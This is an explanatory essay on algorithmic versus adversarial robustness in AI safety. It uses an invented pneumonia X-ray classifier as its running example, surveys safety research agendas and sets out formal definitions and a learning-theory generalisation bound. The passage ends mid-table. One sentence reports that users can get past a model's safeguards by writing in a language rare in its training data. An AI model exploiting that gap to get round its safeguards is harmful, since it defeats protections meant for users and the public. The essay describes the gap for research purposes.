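# Algorithmic robustness in AI safety and how it differs from adversarial robustness

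## Background: trained models, changed conditions and robustness in AI safety

Algorithmic robustness is the ability of a computational system to keep performing when its task or environment changes for ordinary reasons, such as new weather for a self-driving car or new patients for a diagnostic program. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep performing when someone chooses inputs or data to make the system fail. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, covers both, and its researchers often call either one "robustness".

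The phrase "algorithmic robustness" is not standard in that field, and it has two separate origins. In 2010, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor used it for a formal property of learning algorithms, which is roughly that a model's error on a new example stays close to its error on a similar training example. The broader meaning given above comes from *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023), a short paper for researchers, engineers and policymakers. Most safety researchers don't use the phrase in either sense. They refer to natural, non-adversarial or out-of-distribution robustness, or to the problem itself, which they call distribution shift.

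### Models, loss and the test score

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Programmers choose its general form, and a training procedure sets its many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a hospital might want software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its engineers could collect 40,000 past images, each given the label "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" by a radiologist, and use them to train a model. The model would then take in an image and return an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A model that sorts inputs into categories like this is called a classifier.

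During training, the loss measures how wrong a single output is, given the true label. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. If the patient has pneumonia and the model returns 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it returns 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The training procedure runs through the images many times and makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss.

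A low loss on those same images does little to show that the model will work on new images, because a model with millions of parameters can come close to memorising the ones it was trained on. Engineers therefore hold some images back. Here, 39,000 images form the training set, which is used to set the parameters, and the other 1,000 form the test set, which the training procedure never uses. Suppose the classifier gets 94% of the test images right when any output above 0.5 counts as a prediction of pneumonia.

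Why should anyone expect 94% on next month's patients? The usual answer relies on the idea of a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An outcome here is a pair (*x*, *y*): an image and its label. The hospital's patients, scanners and radiologists together produce such pairs, some kinds often and others rarely, and the distribution *p*₀ describes how often. What the engineers would like to know is the expected loss, the average over everything that *p*₀ could produce:

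*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *p*₀,

where *f* is the model and ℓ the loss. Nobody can compute this, since nobody has every possible patient, but the average over the test set estimates it. The estimate is sound if the training pairs, the test pairs and the future pairs all come from the same distribution and no draw affects another. That is the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Under it the uncertainty of a test score shrinks with the square root of the number of test images. For a score of 94% on 1,000 images, the 95% margin is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

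Either half of the assumption can fail. Independence fails if some of a patient's five X-rays are in the training set and others are in the test set. The model is then tested on a chest it has in effect already been trained on, so its score is too high. The second half fails when the process that produces the pairs changes.

### The move to a second hospital

Suppose a second hospital, in another city, starts using the classifier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses *p*₀ for the distribution that the training data came from and *p*\* for the distribution on which the model is used. Here, *p*₀ describes the first hospital and *p*\* the second. The margin of 1.5 points applies only to *p*₀. A test set ten times larger from the first hospital would narrow the margin but would not test the classifier on *p*\*.

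How far the score falls depends on what the model learned in training. Suppose staff at the first hospital use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and this machine prints a small mark in the corner of the image. Bedridden patients have pneumonia more often, so the mark predicts the label. The model can lower its loss by using either the mark or a shadow on the lung, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

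A very crude model would label an image as pneumonia if it had the mark and as healthy if it didn't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images at the first hospital show pneumonia, and the mark appears on 270 of these and on 70 of the other 700. The model gets 270 + 630 = 900 images right, or 90%. At the second hospital, 300 of 1,000 images also show pneumonia, but staff use the portable machine for half of all patients, whatever their illness. The mark therefore appears on 150 of the pneumonia images and 350 of the others, and the model gets only 150 + 350 = 500 right, which is no better than chance. A real classifier would also use signs in the lungs, so its accuracy would fall less, perhaps from 94% to 80%. This drop would occur without any attack. The first hospital's test set could not have exposed the problem, because the mark predicted pneumonia just as well there as in the training set.

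When conditions change, a model can be confident in its mistakes as well as less accurate. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Some of the co-authors of *Concrete Problems* had seen this in their own work. The paper also gives the medical example of a classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. In the invented hospital, a pneumonia patient whose image lacks the mark might get a score of 0.02 and go to the bottom of the pile. Jensen and colleagues describe the same pattern as performance "cliffs", where a system that was doing well fails badly with little warning.

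For this reason, Amodei and colleagues want the model to often perform well on *p*\*. When it performs badly, they want there to be some internal sign of it, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. This is hard because engineers usually have plenty of labelled data from *p*₀ and little or none from *p*\*. The second hospital could measure the fall to 80% only after its own radiologists had labelled many of its images.

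Similar gaps appear in real deployments, though their causes are harder to separate than in an invented case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a medical study in which models that scored well on benchmarks (standardised tests) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Changed conditions are one explanation. Another, also raised in the report, is that many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are supposed to, in which case the scores were misleading before conditions changed.

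### The model and the system around it

A hospital uses a model as part of an AI system, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, to support practical use. In the X-ray example, the system includes the software that fetches images from the scanner and resizes them, the cut-off of 0.5, the list that puts urgent cases first, and the screen on which a radiologist reads the result.

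Either the model or the system can fail without the other. The model may lose accuracy at the second hospital while the system stays safe, because a radiologist reads every image anyway or a filter rejects images from scanners it does not recognise. The system may also fail while the model stays accurate. For example, the second hospital's software may send images with black and white reversed, which is a fault in the connection to the model. Or the second hospital may have one radiologist where the first had six, and be unable to keep up with a rate of false alarms that the first could handle. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify whether it is about the model or the system.

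The distinction matters more for the AI products now in wide use, because developers connect models to tools, memory and outside interfaces. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that an evaluation's result may depend substantially on how the system was configured. Testing the model alone can therefore miss weaknesses that appear only when the model can browse the web or run code, as well as protections that the surrounding software provides.

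### How robustness became a theme of AI safety

Engineers and statisticians worried about changed conditions long before anyone spoke of AI safety. *Concrete Problems* included this concern in a short list of safety problems that were ready for experiments. The paper focused on accidents, in which a designer had some objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Some accidents come from a wrong objective, others from an objective that is impractical to check often, and others from the learning process even when the objective is right. The paper placed "robustness to distributional shift" in the last group, along with safe exploration.

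The running example was an office-cleaning robot. Harsh cleaning materials that had worked well on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Neither example involves an attacker. Amodei and colleagues supported work on security but treated it as a different class of problem, so robustness on this first list meant coping with ordinary change. The list was still a reference point in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* compared three of its problems with real-world cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks had neglected.

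A year later, Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017), most of them at DeepMind, added attackers to the list. They built a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents that learn from reward. Each world had a reward that the agent could observe and a hidden performance function that scored what the designers wanted. A problem was one of specification if the two differed, and one of robustness if they agreed but the agent could still go wrong. The X-ray classifier could fail in either way. Its specification is at fault if the loss treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad while the doctors think a miss is far worse. Its failure at the second hospital is one of robustness. The hazards in these worlds included shifts in distribution, adversaries and an agent's changes to itself.

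In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, writing for DeepMind, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* that the company's later posts would broadly fit into this framework. Robustness, previously one item in a list of five, was now one of the subject's three main divisions.

Robustness kept that rank in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with *Concrete Problems*. *Unsolved Problems* divides ML safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment (getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify) and systemic safety. Robustness covers both attacks and rare, extreme events, including "Black Swans", which lie outside all prior experience. For example, a stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt, and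 a driving system that misreads it can kill someone. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the two kinds of robustness might be unified, because a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do may also withstand extreme events that arise by chance.

The 2021 agenda also split the two demands made in 2016. It classed performing well under changed conditions as robustness, and recognising unfamiliar inputs and giving accurate estimates of confidence as monitoring. "Robustness" in the 2021 agenda therefore covers only part of what the word covered in 2016.

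### Robustness in the agendas of 2025 and 2026

Recent agendas define robustness broadly but give most of the space to attacks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It calls a system robust if it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure. The section on building robust systems, however, discusses inputs meant to break the model, tampering with its parameters, and copying its abilities by training another model to imitate it, all of which involve a malicious user or rival.

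In their section on testing, they return to ordinary change and say that robustness testing should cover novel contexts. One of its two topics is how several AI systems behave together. A self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because they may not behave exactly as humans do. This is the same problem as in the second hospital, except that the change comes from other machines instead of new patients.

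The *International AI Safety Report* divides the subject differently. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when users are malicious. Their glossary has no entry for algorithmic robustness. The report lists failures on unfamiliar inputs under *reliability*, in a table of documented problems that gives the example of images misclassified when the lighting or context shifts. It covers deliberate attacks in a separate box. This arrangement fits poorly with the glossary, which ties a system's reliability to "the conditions for which it was designed", so a model that fails at a hospital it wasn't designed for would not count as unreliable.

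Both documents concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, so a classifier that only reads chest X-rays falls outside their scope. It is still a useful example because the change in conditions is easy to identify. One hospital supplied the training data and another did not. It is much harder to decide which conditions count as new for a model trained on a large part of the internet, though some cases are fairly clear. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data. The change in conditions is the same whether users write in that language because they speak it or because they want to defeat the safeguards.

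The 2026 edition of the Singapore agenda keeps the broad definition of robustness word for word, but its section on building robust systems is now titled "Adversarial Robustness". Robustness testing now falls under red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Much of the concern with ordinary conditions falls under evaluation, where Casper and Mindermann report consistent gaps between AI agents' apparent abilities on benchmarks and the real tasks they can do reliably.

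## Algorithmic robustness as stability under ordinary change

Jensen and colleagues, who gave algorithmic robustness its broad meaning, belonged to a task force on socio-technical resilience at the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research (Griffin, *CCC Council Members Publish White Paper on Algorithmic Robustness*, 2023). Whenever a system is shown to perform well, they wanted engineers and regulators to ask how well it would perform under realistic changes. They also thought robustness was often easier to achieve than the goals it supports, such as fairness and accountability, which are more subjective.

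Their analysis splits an application into a system, a task and an environment. For a self-driving car, the system is the control software, the task is to reach the passenger's chosen destination, and the environment consists of the roads, the traffic and the weather. A new destination changes the task, while roadworks change the environment. In the hospital example, the system is the classifier with its surrounding software, the task is to detect pneumonia, and the environment includes the patients, the X-ray machines and the staff. The move to the second hospital changes the environment. Asking the same software to tell viral from bacterial pneumonia would change the task.

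Performance can mean travel time, fuel use, safety or anything else people want from the system, so a system may be robust by one measure and fragile by another. For example, a car that drives as fast on snow as on a dry road has the same travel time but is less safe.

Jensen and colleagues treat robustness as relative and continuous. It is relative because a change can make a task harder for every system, even a theoretically perfect one. Any car crosses a city more slowly in a blizzard than on a clear day, so we can't judge one car's slowdown without knowing how much others would slow down. Robustness is continuous because a system can be more or less robust than the alternatives, but there is no threshold above which it counts as robust outright.

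### Invariant, responsive and adaptive systems

A system can maintain its performance by ignoring the change. Jensen and colleagues call such a system invariant, and give the example of a car that drives the same way whatever the light, temperature or road conditions. The pneumonia classifier would benefit from being invariant to the mark that the portable X-ray machine prints in the corner. If its output is the same with and without the mark, it no longer matters which patients the second hospital's staff X-ray with that machine. Engineers might achieve this by cropping the corners off every image before training.

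A responsive system changes its behaviour to suit the conditions but retains nothing afterwards. A car might slow down when snow or leaves hide the road, and do the same the next time. The hospital's software could read the scanner's model number from the image file and apply the right brightness correction, or send images from an unknown scanner straight to a radiologist.

An adaptive system changes itself and keeps what it learns, like a car that learns from experience how wind-blown dust affects its braking. The second hospital could retrain the classifier on its own labelled images, but this takes time and labels, and the classifier might lose some of what it had learned before. Jensen and colleagues note that some systems that continue learning after deployment "forget" earlier skills, so they perform worse when the old conditions return.

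All else equal, they prefer invariance because an invariant system needs no time to adjust. Responsive and adaptive systems can cope with a wider range of changes. One system can combine all of these methods.

Some engineers use "robust" more narrowly. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) calls a network robust if it withstands disturbances without changing its decisions, behaviour or configuration, and "adaptable" if it adjusts any of these. By this definition, only the invariant classifier is robust. The narrow definition is useful to an engineer who needs to know whether a change will require any action, but the broad one is enough for a patient, who cares only whether the diagnosis is right.

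### The exclusion of attacks

The definition itself does not rule out attackers, who also change a system's environment. Jensen and colleagues exclude attacks in a footnote, where they limit their paper to natural or incidental changes and observe that people usually discuss deliberate changes under "security" or "resilience". Yet their list of relevant research areas includes adversarial learning, which deals with people who disrupt a system on purpose, for instance by tampering with its training data. The programme they cite, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception.

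This is not a contradiction, because research on attacks can help with ordinary change without being about it. But the list suggests that the footnote limits the paper's scope rather than marking off a different property. Suppose a healthy person adds a fake portable-machine mark to an X-ray to get a sick note. The classifier would fail because it relies on the mark, just as it did at the second hospital. The two cases differ in how the mark got there. Staff add marks as part of their routine, without regard to the classifier, whereas a cheat puts one where it will do the most damage. This difference may leave no trace in the classifier or the image.

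Other authors include resistance to attacks in robustness. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, treat adversarial and non-adversarial robustness as two forms of one ability. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in the handbook entry *Safety and Robustness*, include adversarial intervention among the harsh conditions that a robust system must survive. They add that research on attacks has blurred the old distinction between safety, which concerns threats without malicious intent, and security, which concerns intentional ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also groups random disturbances, attacks and distribution shift under robustness.

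### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The definition by Jensen and colleagues leaves open which changes count and how much loss is acceptable. In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers of science Freiesleben and Grote (2023) fill these gaps. They argue that "this model is robust" is incomplete because it leaves out what stays stable and under which changes.

Their definition has four parts. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, and the *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the set of changes to the modifier that count. The *tolerance* is the largest change in the target that is still acceptable. The target is robust to the modifier if no intervention in the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, *T* is robust to *M* over the domain *D* with tolerance *α* if and only if

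for every *m* in *D*: *d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α*,

where *d* measures the distance between two values of the target. (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, build on this scheme when they separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what".) A supplier of the pneumonia classifier might fill in the definition like this:

| Part | Meaning | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
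| Target, *T* | What must stay stable | Accuracy in use, which is 94% at the first hospital |
| Modifier, *M* | What changes | The hospital that uses the classifier |
| Domain, *D* | The changes that count | Five hospitals that plan to buy it |
| Distance, *d* | How to measure a change in the target | Difference in percentage points |
| Tolerance, *α* | The largest acceptable change | 3 points |

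The classifier fails if the five hospitals include the second one, where its accuracy is 80%, 14 points below 94%. It would fail even if its accuracy at the other four stayed within one point of 94%, because the condition must hold for every *m*. It would pass if the tolerance were 15 points, or if the supplier dropped the second hospital from the domain. A supplier who chooses the domain after seeing the results can therefore make almost any classifier look robust.

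Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user. They reject a universal domain because every model performs worse under some conditions. The tolerance also depends on the use, and they would set it much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The term "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that someone sets *M* to the value *m*, rather than selecting the cases where *M* happened to have that value. The difference can be large, as the crude model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds the corner mark shows. At the first hospital, 340 of 1,000 images have the mark, and 270 of those 340 patients have pneumonia, so the model is right on 79% of marked images. If the staff started using the portable machine for everyone, all 1,000 images would have the mark, and the model would label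 them all as pneumonia and be right about only 300, or 30%. The definition refers to this 30%, the accuracy that would result if someone made the change, whether or not anyone does.

Two details of the formula need care. A distance has no direction, so a hospital where accuracy rose from 94% to 99% would also break a 3-point tolerance. Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, avoid this by asking only that performance not degrade below the permitted level. The formula also gives a yes-or-no answer, while Jensen and colleagues think of robustness as a matter of degree. One can get a degree from it by asking for the smallest tolerance that a system would pass:

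*α*\* = the largest value of *d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) for any *m* in *D*.

The X-ray classifier has an *α*\* of 14 points. Another classifier with an *α*\* of 5 points over the same five hospitals would be more robust.

Freiesleben and Grote count adversarial robustness as one kind of robustness, in which someone in the environment is working against the model. Their formula covers this case because a condition that holds for every *m* in the domain holds whether chance or an attacker picks *m*, as long as the attacker cannot go outside the domain. Jensen and colleagues' footnote then amounts to a restriction on the domain.

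The target can also be something other than accuracy, such as a single prediction. For example, a developer might ask whether erasing the mark changes one patient's diagnosis. Another possible target is an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the output. Freiesleben and Grote cite work in which some of these maps were robust to changes in the model itself. This robustness is a defect, because a map that stays the same when the model changes cannot explain the model.

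### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Stability can be worthless in a classifier as well. A program that answers "no pneumonia" to every image is perfectly stable, however the scanners or patients change. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, postulate that a constant classifier is always maximally robust, because they treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the same example and calls such a model useless.

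The program's accuracy is less stable than its answers. At both hospitals 700 of 1,000 patients are healthy, so it scores 70% at each. If an epidemic left half the patients with pneumonia, it would score 50%. The program is therefore robust to any change when the target is its predictions, but only to changes that keep the proportion of sick patients the same when the target is its accuracy.

Tibo and colleagues also prove a simple lower bound on a classifier's accuracy after a change. Let *a* be its accuracy before the change, *e* the probability that the change alters the true label, and *s* the probability that it alters the classifier's answer. Accuracy after the change is at least *a* − *e* − *s*, because a correct answer remains correct if neither the label nor the answer changes. If *a* is 94%, *e* is 1% and *s* is 4%, accuracy is still at least 89%. The constant program has an *s*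 of zero, but if its *a* is 70%, the bound guarantees at most 70% accuracy.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) notes that when a classifier's accuracy is below one half, greater stability lowers its accuracy under disturbance. For example, a classifier might choose between two labels and be right 30% of the time. If noise flips a random tenth of its answers, 3% of all answers change from right to wrong and 7% change from wrong to right, so accuracy rises to 34%, whereas a perfectly stable version would stay at 30%.

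Freiesleben and Grote would not call the constant program robust in any useful sense. They think it is meaningful to ask about robustness only when a model already works well under its training conditions, and say that for any other model robustness is "the least of its problems". This seems right, but the formula doesn't include that requirement, so the user has to add it. One way is to use the *acceptance criterion* described by Owotogbe and colleagues, which states what result is good enough, such as a maximum change in output or a minimum accuracy. A hospital that requires at least 85% accuracy will reject the constant program however stable it is.

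### A better model that is less stable

Requiring a minimum accuracy and limiting how far accuracy may fall can favour different models. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 95% at the first hospital to 85% at the second, while model B's falls from 90% to 84%. With a tolerance of 8 points, B is robust because it loses 6 points and A is not because it loses 10, even though A is more accurate at both hospitals.

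A ratio gives the same ranking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. On this measure, A would score 0.89 (85/95) and B 0.93 (84/90). Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores to be separate from accuracy, so B's higher score doesn't imply that anyone should choose B. Effective robustness, another measure, compares a model's accuracy after a shift with the accuracy predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

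If only these two hospitals matter, the buyer should choose A. B's stability becomes valuable when conditions may get worse. If a third hospital differed from the first by twice as much as the second does, and losses doubled too, A's accuracy would fall to 75% and B's to 78%. Real losses may not grow in proportion to the difference, so this projection justifies testing both models at a third hospital but not yet buying B. Stability also matters to people who have planned for a certain number of errors. A's error rate triples from 5% to 15%, while B's rises from 10% to 16%. A clinic with just enough staff to catch A's mistakes at the first hospital would have far too few at the second.

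### A change that makes the task harder

A model can also lose accuracy because the new images are harder to read, even for experts. Suppose the second hospital's scanner is old and produces grainy images. A panel of expert radiologists scores 97% on images from the first hospital and 90% on images from the second, while a classifier falls from 94% to 86% on the same images. The classifier has lost 8 points, but the experts have lost 7, so the gap between them has grown only from 3 points to 4.

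Jensen and colleagues had this case in mind when they called robustness relative. Freiesleben and Grote's formula has no term for difficulty, though a user can make the gap between the model's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy the target. But nobody knows the best achievable accuracy. Expert accuracy can stand in for it, but it is a poor substitute on tasks where models already do better than people.

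An easier task can hide a weakness in the same way. If a third hospital saw mostly advanced cases, the experts might score 99% there. A classifier that stayed at 94% would be within any tolerance, even though its gap to the experts had grown from 3 points to 5.

The difficulty of individual images can also distort comparisons between classifiers. One common measure of robustness averages how far each test input can move before the classifier changes its answer. Some inputs lie so close to the border between two classes that even a perfect classifier would change its answer after a small move. The average therefore depends on how many such inputs the test set includes. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) gives an example in which the plain average favours one of two classifiers and an average adjusted for difficulty favours the other.

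### Generalisation, extrapolation and uncertainty

Freiesleben and Grote consider whether any of several more established concepts could replace robustness. One is generalisation, which usually means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. The X-ray classifier generalises well in this sense, scoring 94% on the first hospital's test set, but still fails at the second hospital. Some researchers use "out-of-distribution generalisation" to cover such failures. Freiesleben and Grote object that this phrase doesn't specify which new distributions count or how large a drop is acceptable, and that it applies only to performance, not to targets such as explanations. The first objection is weak, since anyone could specify a domain and a tolerance for out-of-distribution generalisation too.

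Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data. A classifier trained on adults' X-rays extrapolates when it classifies a child's. Extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so that a given shadow still indicates pneumonia. Robustness also covers cases where that relation changes. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model trained in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and a dry cough and loss of smell were no longer such clear signs of it. The model could then misclassify even familiar combinations of symptoms, which require no extrapolation.

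Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a result might vary, and gives more weight to likelier conditions. Robustness requires the result to stay within a set tolerance under every condition in the domain, however unlikely. Suppose a supplier sells the classifier to one of 20 hospitals, each equally likely, and accuracy would fall by 1 point at 19 of them and by 14 at the other. The expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 14, or 1.65 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, the classifier is not robust over the 20 hospitals, because the loss at one of them would be 14 points. Freiesleben and Grote think uncertainty estimates are most helpful for single predictions, where a doctor can disregard a doubtful output. They prefer robustness for judging a whole model, because people rarely have good probabilities for the conditions in which it will be used.

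### Reliability and resilience

Writers use "reliability" in several incompatible ways. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, starts from accuracy on a model's training distribution and brings in robustness for conditions that differ from it. Engineers define reliability over a period of time. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat it as whether a system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. An X-ray system that crashes every week is unreliable in this sense even if its patients and scanners never change. Pan and colleagues point out that average benchmark accuracy does not measure reliability.

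Rabanser and colleagues make robustness one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency across repeated runs, predictability of failures, and limits on the harm that failures cause. Like Jensen and colleagues, they leave out attacks. They tested AI agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In one set of tests, they caused faults in the agents' tools or reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Most of the agents coped well with the faults, but many did worse when the wording changed. An agent could therefore cope with a broken tool but do worse when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

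Resilience usually includes recovery. *Resilience* (2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which deals with electricity grid control, measures it by how far performance falls, how long the decline lasts and how long recovery takes. A system can have either robustness or resilience without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teams of simulated agents that recovered well from bad starting positions but failed under constant noise, and others that handled the noise but could not recover from a bad start.

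The adaptive systems that Jensen and colleagues describe fall on the border between robustness and resilience. Suppose the second hospital's classifier scores 80% in its first month and then, after retraining, 93% for the next eleven. It is 14 points below the original 94% in the first month, but its average over the year is about 92%, which is within 3 points. Whether it counts as robust depends on the period over which the hospital measures accuracy, so a claim that an adaptive system is robust has to state that period.

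### The objection that robustness is an umbrella word

These distinctions may suggest that "robustness" is a loose label for unrelated things. Tocchetti and colleagues (2022) surveyed the literature in *A.I. Robustness* and found the notion ill-defined, with researchers in different branches of machine learning approaching it differently. Freiesleben and Grote take the objection seriously, because a general theory of robustness is bound to fail if the label covers phenomena with no shared structure.

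They reply that the structure exists. Noise in an image, a new hospital, an attack and a loan applicant who learns to game a credit score are all changes to a modifier, and in each case one can ask whether the change moves a target by more than a tolerance. They say that definitions vary because purposes vary. Protection from attacks may be vital for a self-driving car and irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist has to worry instead that people will change their behaviour in response to a forecast and so make it wrong.

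The reply does answer the claim that nothing unites the uses of the word, but it shows only that they share a form of statement, which is general enough to also describe a bridge as robust to wind. The word would support predictions only if success against one kind of change were evidence of success against others, and a shared form cannot guarantee that. Owotogbe and colleagues state the practical rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. For example, a classifier that tolerates grainy images may still depend on the corner mark.

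Freiesleben and Grote also allow the modifier to be almost any earlier step in building a model, including the choice of training algorithm or the amount of data, though many people would describe these cases differently. If a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of training algorithm, it is not robust to that choice, even if the hospitals, scanners and patients never change. Jensen and colleagues count only changes in the task or the environment, so algorithmic robustness in their sense is a narrower property whose modifier must lie outside the system.

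## Algorithmic robustness in learning theory

Algorithmic robustness has a separate meaning in learning theory. It concerns how much higher a model's expected loss on new examples could be than its average loss on training examples from the same source. Engineers usually estimate this difference with a test set. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) looked for a guarantee that needs only the training loss and a property of the learning algorithm, which they called robustness.

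### Cells and the loss inside them

Robustness here means similar losses on similar examples. To make "similar" exact, Xu and Mannor divide the space of all possible examples into *K* non-overlapping cells, which can separate examples by label as well as by input. A learning algorithm is (*K*, *ε*)-robust if some division into *K* cells has the following property. For every training example *s*, and every possible example *z* in the same cell as *s*,

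|ℓ(*f*, *s*) − ℓ(*f*, *z*)| ≤ *ε*,

where *f* is the model that the algorithm produces and ℓ(*f*, *z*) is its loss on *z*. The cells have to be the same for every training set, while *ε* may vary with the training set.

The crude pneumonia model fits this definition. Suppose an algorithm splits the X-rays by whether they have the corner mark, and gives each group the label that most of its training images have. At the first hospital, this produces the crude model. The examples fall into four cells, according to whether they have the mark and whether the patient has pneumonia. All examples in a cell have the same true label and get the same answer, so the model is right about all of them or wrong about all of them. Under the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the algorithm is therefore (4, 0)-robust. Xu and Mannor prove that *ε* is also zero for any classifier that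 takes a majority vote within fixed regions. An *ε* of zero does not imply a low loss, since this model is wrong about every example in two of its four cells.

Xu and Mannor's first example is a large-margin classifier. It has a margin *γ* if every input within distance *γ* of a training input gets the same prediction as that training input, so no training input lies close to the decision boundary. If *N* balls of radius *γ*/2 cover the input space, assigning each point to one ball that contains it divides the space into *N* pieces, and two inputs in the same piece are at most *γ* apart. With two labels, splitting each piece by label gives 2*N* cells. A new example in the same cell as a training example has the same label and, because of the margin, gets the same prediction. The two losses are therefore equal, so the algorithm is (2*N*, 0)-robust.

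### The bound and its proof

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and *M*, and the *n* training examples are i.i.d. Xu and Mannor's Theorem 3 states that for a (*K*, *ε*)-robust algorithm, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

|*R*(*f*) − *R̂*(*f*)| ≤ *ε* + *M* · √((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *R*(*f*) is the expected loss and *R̂*(*f*) the average loss on the training set. The probability refers to the luck of the draw that produced the training set.

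The proof begins by counting. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a new example falls in cell *i*, and *nᵢ* the number of training examples there. The frequency *nᵢ*/*n* should be close to *pᵢ*, and the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality limits how far the frequencies can stray in total:

P(Σ |*nᵢ*/*n* − *pᵢ*| ≥ *λ*) ≤ 2^*K* · exp(−*nλ*²/2).

The factor 2^*K* appears because *K* cells have 2^*K* subsets, and the inequality has to hold even for the subset whose observed frequency is furthest from its probability. Setting the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solving for *λ* gives the square root in the theorem.

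For the rest of the proof, let *Lᵢ* be the average loss over everything that could fall in cell *i*, so that the expected loss is Σ *pᵢLᵢ*. Xu and Mannor compare both the expected loss and the training loss with a third quantity, Σ (*nᵢ*/*n*)*Lᵢ*, which weights the cells by their training frequencies. This quantity differs from the expected loss by at most *M* Σ |*nᵢ*/*n* − *pᵢ*|, because no *Lᵢ* exceeds *M*. It differs from the training loss by at most *ε*, because each training example's loss is within *ε* of the loss at every other point in its cell, and so within *ε* of the cell's average. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

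### The cost of many cells

For the 0–1 loss, *M* is 1. With 100,000 training examples, 1,000 cells and a *δ* of 0.05, 2*K* ln 2 is about 1,386 and 2 ln 20 is about 6, so the second term is √(1,392/100,000), or about 0.118. If *ε* is zero and the model gets 3% of its training examples wrong, its expected error is at most about 15%, with 95% confidence.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Ten bins on each of six features make a million cells, even before any split by label, and the second term is then about 3.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out and is called "vacuous". Bringing the term back to 0.118 would take 100 million examples. X-ray images have far more than six features, since each pixel is one, but 1,000 held-out images were enough to measure the pneumonia classifier's accuracy to within 1.5 points.

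Wider cells reduce *K*, but they also put less similar examples together and so raise *ε*. Suppose each example consists of six numbers between 0 and 1, including the label, and the difference in loss between two examples is never more than the largest difference in any of the six. Then *ε* equals the width of a cell. With 100,000 examples the bound works out as follows:

| Bins per feature | Cells, *K* | *ε* | Second term | Total |
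|---|---|---|---|---|
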